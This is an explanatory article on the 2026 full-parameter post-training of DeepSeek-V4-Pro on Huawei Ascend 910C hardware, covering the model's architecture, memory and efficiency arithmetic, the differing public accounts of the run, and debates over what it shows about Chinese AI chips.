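# The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei Ascend 910C chips in 2026

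## The model, the chip and the kind of training involved

In June 2026 the government of Shenzhen announced that a team from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, two other research bodies and Huawei had given DeepSeek-V4-Pro further training on about a thousand Ascend 910C processors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large language model that anyone may download. The Ascend 910C is Huawei's alternative to the Nvidia chips used to train most large models. The institute's AI Training Platform Team published a technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), in July. The run took place, but people have since disagreed about what it shows. Some of the disagreement is about basic questions, such as whether "a chip" means one piece of silicon or two, and which stage of training the team carried out.

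US export rules restrict which Nvidia processors Chinese firms may buy, and they have changed so often that firms using Nvidia hardware cannot be sure they will be able to buy more. Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers, of which Huawei is the most prominent.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, together with a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. V4-Flash has 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how both models work.

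A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. V4-Pro passes each token through 61 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token on its own. The feed-forward part is a mixture of experts (MoE), made up of 384 small networks called routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the routed experts and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. In the first three layers, a fixed rule based on the token's identity chooses the routed experts instead.

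The sizes of the model's parts explain most of the engineering trouble. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. With 384 routed experts in each of 61 layers, these experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses only seven experts per layer and, with attention and the rest included, 49 billion parameters in all, about 3 per cent of the total. V4-Pro therefore needs the arithmetic of a 49-billion-parameter model but the memory of a 1.6-trillion-parameter one. It also needs a fast network, because no single chip can hold all the experts. In every layer, the system must send tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results.

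The attention part is less standard. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length of the text. V4-Pro alternates between two cheaper schemes. Compressed sparse attention first merges the stored information about every four tokens into one entry, by a weighted average whose weights the model learns. A small scoring network, the lightning indexer, then picks which entries the current token will attend to. For token t and entry s the score is

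I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) · ReLU( q(t, h) · k(s) )

Here k(s) is a vector of 128 numbers that represents the entry, q(t, h) is one of 64 query vectors computed from the current token, and w(t, h) is the current token's weight for that query. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The attention calculation then uses only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. Heavily compressed attention, the other scheme, merges 128 tokens into one entry and uses every entry. Both schemes also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

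With a million tokens of text, the first scheme chooses 1,024 entries out of 250,000, and the second reads about 7,800. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at this length the model needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per new token that the company's previous model, V3.2, needed, and stores 10 per cent as much attention data. The tradeoff is that memory access becomes less regular, because the entries a token needs depend on the text. The chip has to gather scattered pieces of memory, and being very good at multiplying large matrices helps little with that.

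The third unusual component goes by the name of manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. In most models of this type each layer adds its output to its input, so that the signal can travel through many layers without fading; engineers call this a residual connection. V4-Pro carries four parallel copies of that running signal. If X is the stack of four copies and F is the layer, the update is

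X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X)

where A blends the four copies into one input for the layer, C spreads the layer's output back over the four, and B mixes the copies among themselves. DeepSeek found that the unconstrained version often became unstable when many layers followed one another. Its remedy is to force B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, which the software approximates by rescaling columns and rows in turn, 20 times over. A matrix of that kind cannot amplify the signal, and neither can a product of many such matrices, so the guarantee holds through the whole stack.

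This takes little arithmetic but produces a great many tiny operations, each with a fixed overhead. DeepSeek wrote special kernels for mHC (a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip). With these and some rescheduling, it held the extra time to 6.7 per cent of a pipeline stage in training. A team that moves the model to a different make of chip has to find or write equivalent kernels.

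Outsiders can attempt such a move because DeepSeek published the weights. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, noted on the day of release that the files came under the permissive MIT licence, took up 865 gigabytes, and probably made V4-Pro the largest open-weights model then available. Anyone with enough hardware can load the weights and continue training without DeepSeek's permission, whereas with a closed model an outsider can only send in questions and perhaps use a tuning service sold by the vendor. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an official release of that name has since replaced the preview, and the model dashboard of the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the newer version at 1.7 trillion parameters. The Shenzhen team worked with the 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

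### The Ascend 910C and the CloudMatrix384

The best public description of the hardware comes from Huawei itself. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 910C as the company's flagship AI processor of 2024. It consists of two identical dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Each die has its own share of the memory and its own network links, and software can treat it as a separate processor. Huawei calls these processors NPUs, for neural processing units, but the term can refer to either the package or a single die. Zuo and colleagues mostly use it for the package. *SLAI T-Rex* lists 64 gigabytes of memory per NPU, which matches one die, so the Shenzhen team appears to count dies. The same machine can therefore be described as having either 384 or 768 NPUs.

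| | One die | One package (910C) | CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 768 |
| Peak BF16 rate | 376 TFLOPS | 752 TFLOPS | about 289,000 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | about 49 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | about 1,230 TB/s |
| Matrix cores | 24 | 48 | 18,432 |
| Vector cores | 48 | 96 | 36,864 |

The figures in the first two columns come from Zuo and colleagues; those in the third are the package figures multiplied by 384. A TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and BF16 is the 16-bit number format used for much of the training of large models. The matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, multiply blocks of numbers and supply nearly all of the peak rate. The vector cores handle element-by-element operations, such as adding two lists of numbers or converting numbers from one format to another. The matrix cores are idle while an operation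 runs on the vector cores or waits on memory.

On paper, one 910C is much weaker than Nvidia's current B200 processor. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, lists the 910C at 780 TFLOPS in BF16 against the B200's 2,500, with 128 gigabytes of memory against 192 and 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth against 8. (Huawei's own paper gives 752 TFLOPS. The difference is under 4 per cent, but it changes any efficiency figure calculated as a share of the peak rate.) The 910C is also no longer Huawei's newest chip. Lockwood notes in *Ascend 910* that its successor, the Ascend 950, had entered commercial use by September 2026.

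Huawei compensates for the weaker chip by linking many of them closely. The CloudMatrix384 SuperPOD puts 384 packages and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors into 16 racks, in 48 nodes of eight packages each, and connects them through a network called the Unified Bus. In most clusters, chips exchange data much faster within a node than between nodes. In the SuperPOD, the two speeds are nearly equal. Zuo and colleagues measured 167 gigabytes per second when a die reads from another in its own node and 164 when it reads from one in a different node, though the delay rises from 1.2 to 1.9 microseconds. This near-uniform bandwidth is probably the machine's most useful property for a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens between chips. A second network connects one SuperPOD to the next, with about an eighth of the bandwidth per package.

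The 910C's cores work with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, but lack native support for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that recent Nvidia chips offer. Programs for the chip go through CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software layer. Huawei also supplies an adapter for PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, so that ordinary model code will run on the chip. How fast the code runs depends on whether somebody has written good kernels for the operations it uses.

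### Inference, pre-training and post-training

Running a finished model is called inference. The input passes forward through the layers to produce a token, and the model does not change. Ascend hardware had handled inference for DeepSeek's models well before the Shenzhen run. Zuo and colleagues tested only inference, using the older DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions that the company tested its scheme for spreading experts across processors on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and those results are also inference speeds.

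Training adds two steps to the forward pass. A backward pass computes the gradients, which show in which direction a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. The optimizer then uses them to update the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and needs its own kernels, so a chip that serves a model well may still train it badly.

Pre-training comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model starts from random numbers and learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, 33 trillion tokens in the case of V4-Pro. Formally, training lowers the sum

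L = − Σₜ log p( xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ )

in which p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.

The Shenzhen team uses "post-training" for everything after that, which includes several kinds of training. Continued pre-training (CPT) keeps the same loss but trains the model on more documents, now mainly from one chosen field. The team's field was operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and routing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of an instruction and a good answer, and counts the loss only on the answer's tokens. Here the instruction might describe a delivery problem in words, and the answer would be a program that passes the problem to a solver. *SLAI T-Rex* describes CPT as settling what the model knows and SFT as settling how it responds. That is a fair description of the intention, but both stages update the same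 weights with nearly the same loss, and some knowledge surely enters through SFT.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model must generate a lot of text in the process, so the hardware has to alternate between inference and training. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning for V4. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to imitate them all. The Shenzhen recipe consists of CPT followed by SFT, with no reinforcement learning.

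The choice of CPT affects how the result should be read, because a step of CPT is much the same job for the chips as a step of pre-training. Both use the same forward and backward passes and the same loss on every token, and some labs would call CPT a late part of pre-training. The two differ in duration, scale and starting point. The difference in scale is very large. DeepSeek's pre-training took in up to 94.4 million tokens in a single step, while the Shenzhen team prepared about 10,000 examples for SFT, which would have to average more than 9,000 tokens each to fill one such step.

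The team reports full-parameter training, in which every weight can change. Adapter methods instead freeze the original weights and train a small addition. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen one. One of V4-Pro's expert matrices has 22 million entries, and a rank-16 adapter for it would have about 164,000 trainable numbers, or 0.7 per cent as many. Most people who customise open models use a method of this kind, mainly because it needs much less memory.

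### The memory sum

The standard optimizer for language models is Adam, or its close variant AdamW, which the Shenzhen team used. For every parameter it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each change. It also keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, because many updates are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. With weights and gradients in BF16, the account for 1.6 trillion parameters looks like this:

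| Held for each parameter | Bytes | Total for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 3.2 TB |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Running average of its square, 32-bit | 4 | 6.4 TB |
| Sum | 16 | 25.6 TB |

At 64 gigabytes per die, 25.6 terabytes fill 400 dies, or 200 packages, a little over half of a CloudMatrix384. The download is about a thirtieth of that size. Leaving out gradients and optimizer data and keeping only the weights reduces the size by a factor of eight. DeepSeek also stores the routed experts at four bits per number instead of 16, which reduces it by nearly another factor of four.

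This calculation is a rule of thumb. Many systems hold gradients in 32 bits, which would bring the total to 28.8 terabytes and 450 dies. The calculation also leaves out the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again, which grow with the length of the text and the number of examples processed at once. The host computers can hold the optimizer's three rows in their ordinary memory until the update. Moving all three there would leave 6.4 terabytes on the chips, or 100 dies' worth, and the Shenzhen team used this kind of swapping. The model's sparsity does not reduce the memory needed, because although each token uses only 3 per cent of the parameters, different tokens use different parameters, and practically every expert receives a gradient over a whole batch.

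Training an adapter would require only the first row of this memory for the frozen weights, which is 3.2 terabytes, or 50 dies, plus a little for the adapter itself. Most groups that could train an adapter for V4-Pro therefore lack the resources to train all its parameters. The Shenzhen team did so on 64-gigabyte dies, which is part of the achievement, however one judges the speed.

### Model FLOPs utilization

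For speed the usual yardstick is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It compares the arithmetic that the model strictly requires with the arithmetic that the chips could do at their peak:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

A common estimate for the operations per token is six times the number of active parameters: two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. With 49 billion active parameters, V4-Pro needs about 294 billion operations per token, excluding the comparisons inside attention. If 400 dies processed 128,000 tokens per second, the model would require 37,600 trillion operations per second. The dies could deliver 400 × 376 = 150,400 trillion, so the MFU would be 25 per cent.

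This made-up example shows how a reported figure can go wrong. Counting packages instead of dies, while keeping the peak rate of a single die, would give 50 per cent for the same run. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of only the active ones would give more than 800 per cent, an impossible figure that makes the mistake easy to spot. Many systems also use recomputation, which saves memory by discarding activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. If they do so throughout, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter, but MFU deliberately counts only the six that are useful work, so chips can be busier than their MFU suggests.

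No training run reaches 100 per cent MFU, because chips have to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for slower ones to finish. A sparse model such as V4-Pro makes them wait more often. The Shenzhen team reports an MFU of 34.22 per cent on V4-Pro. Because MFU is measured against each chip's own peak, a slow chip that is kept busy can have a higher MFU than a fast one that is often idle, and still take longer to do the same job.

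## What was announced in June and what was published in July

The Shenzhen government made the first public announcement of the run on 5 June 2026, in a post on its official social media account. Chinese news sites carried it within hours. 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), published on a finance portal at 13:36 that day, summarises the post. The government reported an MFU above 30 per cent and a 14 per cent gain in the efficiency of the key training kernels. It also said that every indicator met "industrial-grade" operating standards, but did not name any standard.

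An hour later, the financial newspaper *Securities Times* (证券时报) published a longer account, *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练*, taken from the *21st Century Business Herald*. According to the article, the team spread the model's parameters across the cluster's cards, balanced the load among the experts to prevent congestion between cards, and built a system to monitor the training. The training ran for more than 1,500 steps without an interruption or an error. The project was also meant to teach young engineers the whole process by having them work on a real run.

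The news reached English readers that evening through the *South China Morning Post*. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) wrote that the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* relied on her newspaper's report instead of the Chinese text. Its writer complained that the announcement came with no benchmarks, no duration, no comparison with Nvidia hardware and no figure for how efficiently the team had used the cluster. The first three complaints were fair at the time, but the Chinese text did give an efficiency figure, the MFU, which Feng had left out.

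Fuller Chinese reports followed on 9 June. According to *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), a news item on the Phoenix portal (凤凰网), the team needed only a month to get both continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning running stably on V4-Pro. The training run passed 1,500 steps with no skipped iterations and no NaN values. NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero, and a single one can spread through the weights and ruin a model. Training software usually skips an iteration when it detects that the gradients have overflowed. The 9 June claim is therefore about numerical stability, while the 5 June claim that nothing interrupted the run also covers hardware failures.

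The month covers the whole project, and the training run was shorter. 凤凰网 reports a final pace of 27 seconds per step, at which 1,500 steps would take a little over 11 hours. The same item mentions several days of continuous training, which fits if the early steps were slower or if the team made more than one run. Either duration is short compared with pre-training, so completing 1,500 steps without a fault is limited evidence of reliability.

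### The July report and its revision

The team published its technical report on 22 July. Dongfang Li, the first name on the list of core contributors, submitted it the next day to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, where it became the top paper of the day. By August the team had revised it. The public account of the work thus went through four stages in about three months:

| | Post of 5 June | Reports of 9 June | Report of 22 July | Revised report, by August |
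|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFU on V4-Pro | above 30% | 34.9% | 34.22% | 34.22% |
| SFT examples | no figure | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Benchmark gains | none | four measures, model not named | V4-Flash | V4-Flash and V4-Pro |

In July, the abstract of *SLAI T-Rex* gave test results only for V4-Flash, the smaller model, and the conclusion described extending the same training to V4-Pro as future work. The revised abstract adds a result for V4-Pro, whose average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent. The revised table of contents also lists a section titled "Scale-Up Validation on DeepSeek-V4-Pro".

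The government announced in June that the team had post-trained V4-Pro, but seven weeks later the team wrote that its post-training experiments used V4-Flash. Both statements can be true. The team used V4-Pro to make the training system fast and stable, and it used V4-Flash, which is much cheaper to train, to work out the data and measure the effect on the model. The first version, published in July, therefore contained evidence of how fast V4-Pro trained but none that the training had improved it. Criticism of this gap was valid in late July but out of date a few weeks later.

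凤凰网 reports the June claim that all four core benchmark measures rose after training on 3,000 examples, but does not say which model the team had tested. In the technical report, V4-Flash trained on 3,000 examples scored worse than the original model on two of the four tests. The June result must have come from a different model, version of the data or scoring method.

June press accounts reported 1,500 clean steps on V4-Pro, but the long-term stability section of *SLAI T-Rex* covers a different run, which was 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning on V4-Flash using 128 NPUs across eight nodes. That run also finished with no skipped or NaN iterations. It is useful evidence of the software's stability, but V4-Flash has about a sixth of V4-Pro's parameters, and the cluster was far smaller than the one in the announcement.

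### Who led the work

Both Chinese accounts of 5 June name the AI training platform project team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute first. The team worked "jointly with" the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and "relevant teams" from Huawei, in that order. The AI platform of Shenzhicheng, a local technology group that the English reports do not mention, supplied the computing power. Only the institute's team signed the technical report, which is consistent with its first place in the Chinese accounts.

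English-language reports gave Huawei more prominence than the Chinese accounts did. Feng accurately described "a research team that includes Huawei", but put Huawei first when she named the partners. Tom's Hardware turned this into a statement that Huawei "carried out the work with" the three research bodies, and its headline called the team "Huawei-led". Nothing in the Chinese accounts supports "Huawei-led". Judging by the announcement and the report, the institute led the work and Huawei took part.

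It is less clear how large a part Huawei played. The report lists 24 core contributors and a larger number of other contributors, all without affiliations, so readers can't tell which of them work for Huawei. 凤凰网 identifies the Huawei unit as GTS, or Global Technical Services. Judging only by its name, this unit is more likely to have helped a customer run Huawei's machines than to have directed a research project. Its engineers may still have done a good deal of the difficult work on the chips.

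On the academic side, five names on the list, including Ruoyu Sun and Zhuohan Wang, are also credited with ORGEval in the bibliography of *SLAI T-Rex*. ORGEval is a method for checking whether a program's mathematical model of a planning problem has the same structure as the correct one, and the team used it as one of its four tests. Operations research is an unusual training field for a chip demonstration, so the choice probably came from these researchers.

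证券时报 reports that, by the team's account and as far as public information shows, this was the first time a third party had fully post-trained V4-Pro on Chinese hardware. Four days later, 凤凰网 left out those qualifications and called the run an industry first. "Third party" here means a party other than DeepSeek. The team was not independent of Huawei, which makes the chips, so the run does not show how well an outside group would manage without Huawei's help.

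### DeepSeek's role and training "from zero"

Some readers concluded that DeepSeek had done the training. Mugglehead's *DeepSeek reportedly completes major AI training run without Nvidia chips* (2026) has this mistake in its headline, although the article names the real participants. DeepSeek's known role was to make the model and publish its weights in April. It has made no known public comment on the run, and both Mugglehead and Tom's Hardware noted its silence.

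The belief that the team trained the model from scratch is more understandable, because the wording of the announcement encourages it. Towards the end, the text in 金融界 contrasts using an existing model for inference with "completing full-parameter training of a model from zero", and says that these technical stages differ clearly in difficulty and in the hardware they need. The next sentence concludes that Chinese chips can now take on the training of top models. The team actually did post-training, which lies between the two stages and is left out of the contrast. A reader who has just learned that the run went beyond inference will naturally assume that the model was trained from zero.

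Headlines in 金融界 and 凤凰网 added to the confusion by dropping 后, the character that separates post-training (后训练) from training (训练), though the articles themselves used it correctly. 证券时报 kept it in its headline. The term "full-parameter" probably also adds to the confusion, though it doesn't describe the weights' starting values. Feng's explanation that the model's "entire architecture" was updated is also imprecise, since post-training changed only the weights and left the layers, experts and attention schemes as DeepSeek had designed them.

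The English-language press covered the main distinction, between post-training and pre-training, rather well. Feng explained it, and Tom's Hardware warned explicitly that the result does not demonstrate pre-training of a frontier model on these chips.

By a rough estimate, the run used far fewer tokens than DeepSeek's original pre-training. The team published recipes for continued pre-training of V4-Flash, and the larger of the two batch sizes in them is 128 sequences of 65,536 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens per step. If all 1,500 steps on V4-Pro had used batches of this size, the team would have trained the model on about 12.6 billion tokens. DeepSeek's pre-training used 33 trillion, about 2,600 times as many.

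### Code, recipes and kernels

The team has released part of what another group would need to repeat the work. *SLAI T-Rex* lists prompt templates, answer-format specifications, settings that control the order of the training data, and code for monitoring a run. It also lists the templates and configuration files for three AI-assisted tools, which clean the data, review samples and diagnose errors.

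An appendix adds the main settings for continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, including the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and how the work was divided among the chips. The continued pre-training settings are for V4-Flash, and they omit the dataset's composition and the details needed to launch the job on a particular cluster. The appendix outlines the prompts for the system that writes synthetic training documents but does not include their full text.

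The release does not include the optimized kernels, which the team plans to publish separately. This is the most important gap for anyone who owns the same hardware. The open-source recipe the team started from ran at about a third of the final speed. Another group could recover some of the difference by following the report's description of how to divide the model among the chips, but for the rest it would have to write its own fast kernels, which is slow and specialised work.

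On 23 July, Hugging Face listed no models or datasets linked to the paper, and the report's written list of released items includes neither the trained weights nor the 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The title page of the revised report does carry the labels "Models" and "Codes", which in papers of this kind normally link to downloads. Access to the weights would let outsiders rerun the tests. The team keeps a registry that links each test score to the checkpoint and training run that produced it. Publishing the relevant entries would be an easy way to show which model produced the scores of 9 June.

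## The main readings of the result

Most writers on the Shenzhen run accept the same basic facts but disagree about how much they prove. The Shenzhen government and the team present the run as proof that Chinese chips can train a leading model. In June, sceptics objected that the announcement contained nothing anyone could check. Other writers accept that the run took place but think it shows little about pre-training, and some are more interested in how fast Huawei's software is improving than in this one run. A writer can hold several of these views. For example, the Tom's Hardware article that attacked the announcement also called post-training on Ascend "a genuine result for the platform".

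### The case made in Shenzhen

According to the announcement, Chinese computing power can now handle training top models. 证券时报 reports that developers around the world had mostly trained trillion-parameter models on high-end foreign hardware, while Chinese chips were used for inference and small-scale fine-tuning. The Shenzhen team went well beyond those uses. Because another company had designed the model, the team had to make the chips run DeepSeek's sparse attention and hyper-connections unchanged and could not choose a simpler design that suited the hardware.

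The government's post compares inference to a one-way road from question to answer, and training to a road with flyovers and feedback loops. According to the post, training takes several times as much computation and communication. This is roughly right, since the backward pass brings the arithmetic to about three times that of inference and the chips also have to exchange gradients.

In a second comparison, 证券时报 likens each card to a member of a large group working on a single enormous maths problem, where nobody may slack off, make a mistake or fall behind. A training step ends only when every chip has finished its share, so one slow or broken card can hold up a thousand others. This is why the announcement emphasises 1,500 steps without an interruption.

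Other parts of the public account are easier to misread. In Feng's English version, the project allowed the model to "self-reflect and adjust". This is a figure of speech for correcting the weights after an error and does not mean that the model learned to reflect on its answers. 证券时报 also explains post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed by methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. The Shenzhen team did not use reinforcement learning, which is a large part of the work in most current post-training.

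The boldest practical claim is in the 凤凰网 account of 9 June, which says that the team now has a stable training capability it can reproduce and deliver to others, and that Chinese hardware can specialise a large model for an industry quickly and cheaply. If this is true, a shipping company or a factory could take an open model and retrain all of it for its own planning problems without any Nvidia chips. So far only this team has done it, with Huawei's help and with kernels it has not yet released, and the "industrial-grade" standard is not further evidence because it is undefined.

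*SLAI T-Rex* makes a narrower claim than the government's conclusion about top models in general, and one that is easier to defend. It covers one stage of training, one family of models and one kind of machine. The team describes the result as a "full-stack pathway" from efficient training on the SuperPOD to a model specialised in operations research. Most published work on post-training large mixture-of-experts models assumes Nvidia's processors or Google's TPUs. Nvidia's chips run thousands of small threads, each handling its own piece of the data. The team classes Ascend as SIMD hardware (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers at once. Code written for one kind of chip rarely runs well on the other, so the team had a gap to fill.

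### The June criticism and the replies

Besides listing what the announcement left out, Tom's Hardware placed it among "a series of dubious claims" by the Chinese state. It also cited an earlier report that DeepSeek had failed to complete a single successful training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Now a city government had announced on social media that a local institute had succeeded at a related task with a much larger model than most groups ever train. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, since the city government had an obvious interest in good news and outsiders had no way to check the claim.

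On 17 June, theanonymousone (2026) shared the article on the forum Hacker News in the post *DeepSeek v4 Pro 1.6T model post-trained by Huawei on 1000 Ascend 910C*. The commenter wg0 replied that OpenAI and Anthropic do not give a running commentary on their training runs either, and that people could judge the model for themselves once it came out.

The first half of this reply has some merit, since the large closed labs rarely publish the utilization or length of a run. But they are seldom trying to prove that a chip works. Nvidia's processors are already known to be capable of training large models, whereas the Shenzhen announcement was about the hardware. Releasing the model would not settle the matter either, because tests on the weights can show how good a model is but not which chips trained it or how long the training took. The commenter also assumed that DeepSeek had done the training.

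The July report and its revision are a much better reply, because they supply most of what Tom's Hardware had asked for:

| Complaint in June | What has since come out | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No benchmarks | Scores before and after training on four operations research tests, for both models | Trained weights, so that outsiders can repeat the tests |
| No duration | More than 1,500 steps, at a final pace of 27 seconds each | A total running time for V4-Pro |
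| No efficiency figure | MFU, already in the Chinese text of 5 June, and later a breakdown of where the time goes | An independent measurement |
| No comparison with Nvidia | A 2.93-fold gain over an open-source recipe on Ascend | The same job on Nvidia chips |
| No comment from DeepSeek | Nothing known | Any statement on the run |

DeepSeek's silence is the least important omission, since the company may have nothing to add, and the lack of a comparison with Nvidia is the most important. The team's 2.93-fold improvement shows how much faster it made its own system, and such a gain is easier to achieve from a slow starting point. A buyer choosing between chips needs to know the time and cost of the same job on each. MFU is not a substitute because, going by published peak rates, an Nvidia B200 at only about 10 per cent MFU would match a 910C package at the team's 34 per cent.

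Before June, the closest thing to a comparison came from DeepSeek's earlier inference tests, in which the 910C reached roughly 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's older H100, according to Tom's Hardware. Training puts different demands on memory and the network, so that figure gives little idea of how the chip would perform in post-training.

### Accepting the run but limiting its meaning

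More cautious writers object to the word "training", though they don't dispute the run itself. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham points out that the word covers several stages, of which pre-training is the expensive one. He sees how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware as a separate question. Tom's Hardware makes the same distinction.

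AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter essay on what DeepSeek-V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia, appeared before the Shenzhen announcement. It argues that running V4 on Huawei's chips does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training, or that Huawei's CANN software has caught up with CUDA. According to the essay, the evidence is strongest for inference, and training is harder to move because it depends most heavily on what Nvidia does best: fast links between chips, well-tested software and reliable clusters.

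After the June run, "inference only" would no longer be a fair description of what Ascend has done, though AI Proem's conclusion about frontier pre-training still holds. At the time of the essay, the main public evidence that anyone had trained a V4 model on Ascend was Huawei's own statement that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. There is now a detailed account of a run that could change every weight of the much larger V4-Pro.

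Another reason for the cautious reading is that V4-Pro was already a finished model when the Shenzhen team started work on it. DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it was pre-trained on. Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that US officials say they were smuggled Nvidia Blackwell processors. If the officials are right, the Shenzhen run shows that Ascend chips can modify a leading model but does not settle whether they can produce one.

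Defenders of the announcement can fairly reply that most of the software needed for pre-training now exists and works, since a step of continued pre-training is much the same job as a step of pre-training. This answers only part of the objection, because pre-training is also larger and longer. A cluster may run for a few days without a rare hardware fault or a slow numerical drift, but over several months it will almost certainly have many of them.

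### The direction of travel

Some observers think the larger trend matters more than any one run. AI Proem describes a learning loop in which DeepSeek adapts a model to Ascend, giving Huawei a demanding program to optimise for. More developers then work with CANN, cloud companies gain experience of running it, and the next model fits the chips better. AI Proem reports that the market believes DeepSeek held V4 back by almost three months to start this loop, a delay that most other Chinese labs could not have withstood.

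On this view, Ascend only has to be good enough for the jobs that Chinese companies have, not better than Nvidia, and that bar is much lower when Nvidia's best chips are unavailable. The Shenzhen run fits the pattern well, whatever it shows about pre-training. An outside group tried a difficult workload, found where the chips were slow and wrote faster kernels, and some young engineers learned how to do it.

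Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) go further in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely primarily on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. They see the relationship as a trade, because Huawei has chips and basic software but no frontier lab to show what they can do (though it has its own Pangu models), while DeepSeek has the models and engineers but cannot buy the computing power it needs.

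Their main evidence is software that DeepSeek released on 30 September. It added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and to several of DeepSeek's own libraries, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for communication between experts and FlashMLA for attention. Engineers at other labs would otherwise have to write much of this code themselves. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) covers DeepSeek's later release of the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a newer model, on Ascend in its own service.

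The forecast is plausible, but "primarily using" Huawei's stack is ambiguous. A company that answers most of its users' questions on Ascend but still pre-trains on Nvidia would arguably satisfy the forecast. The December code is for inference, and Shan and Patel's measurements are of a newer processor, the Ascend 950PR, so we can learn little from either about training on the 910C.

The Shenzhen run also casts doubt on the word "mature". The open-source recipe ran at about a third of the speed the team eventually reached, and users of a mature system should not have to make that much improvement themselves. But the run came several months before DeepSeek's September release, and a team starting today might have less to do if the new libraries work well on the older chip.

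Another commenter in the Hacker News thread, mlsu, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a country with plenty of electricity can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them, because AI work divides easily among many chips. Huawei takes a similar approach with the SuperPOD, but this depends on Huawei being able to make enough chips. McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek admitted in April that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most of its customers.

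### Where the views part

Six questions separate these views, and some are much easier to answer than others.

1. How did the team spread the model across the chips? The press accounts dwell on congestion between the experts, while the team's own timings found the longest delays elsewhere. The answer affects how much the result owes to the SuperPOD's unusually fast network, which an ordinary cluster would lack.

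2. How much work did it take to rewrite the slow operations? If a few general fixes did most of it, Shan and Patel's "mature" looks about right. If each unusual part of DeepSeek's design needed its own specialised kernel, the next new model could bring the same trouble back.

3. How efficient was the run, and on how many chips? The government treats an MFU above 30 per cent as a sign of industrial quality, and the sceptics want to see it next to Nvidia's. It is also unclear whether "a thousand chips" means dies or packages.

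4. Did the training make the model better? V4-Pro scored higher afterwards, but all four tests come from operations research, so they leave its other abilities open.

5. Does the result carry over to pre-training? This is the main disagreement between the Shenzhen government and the more cautious writers. It depends partly on what hardware DeepSeek used for V4, and partly on whether Ascend clusters can run for months as steadily as this one ran for days.

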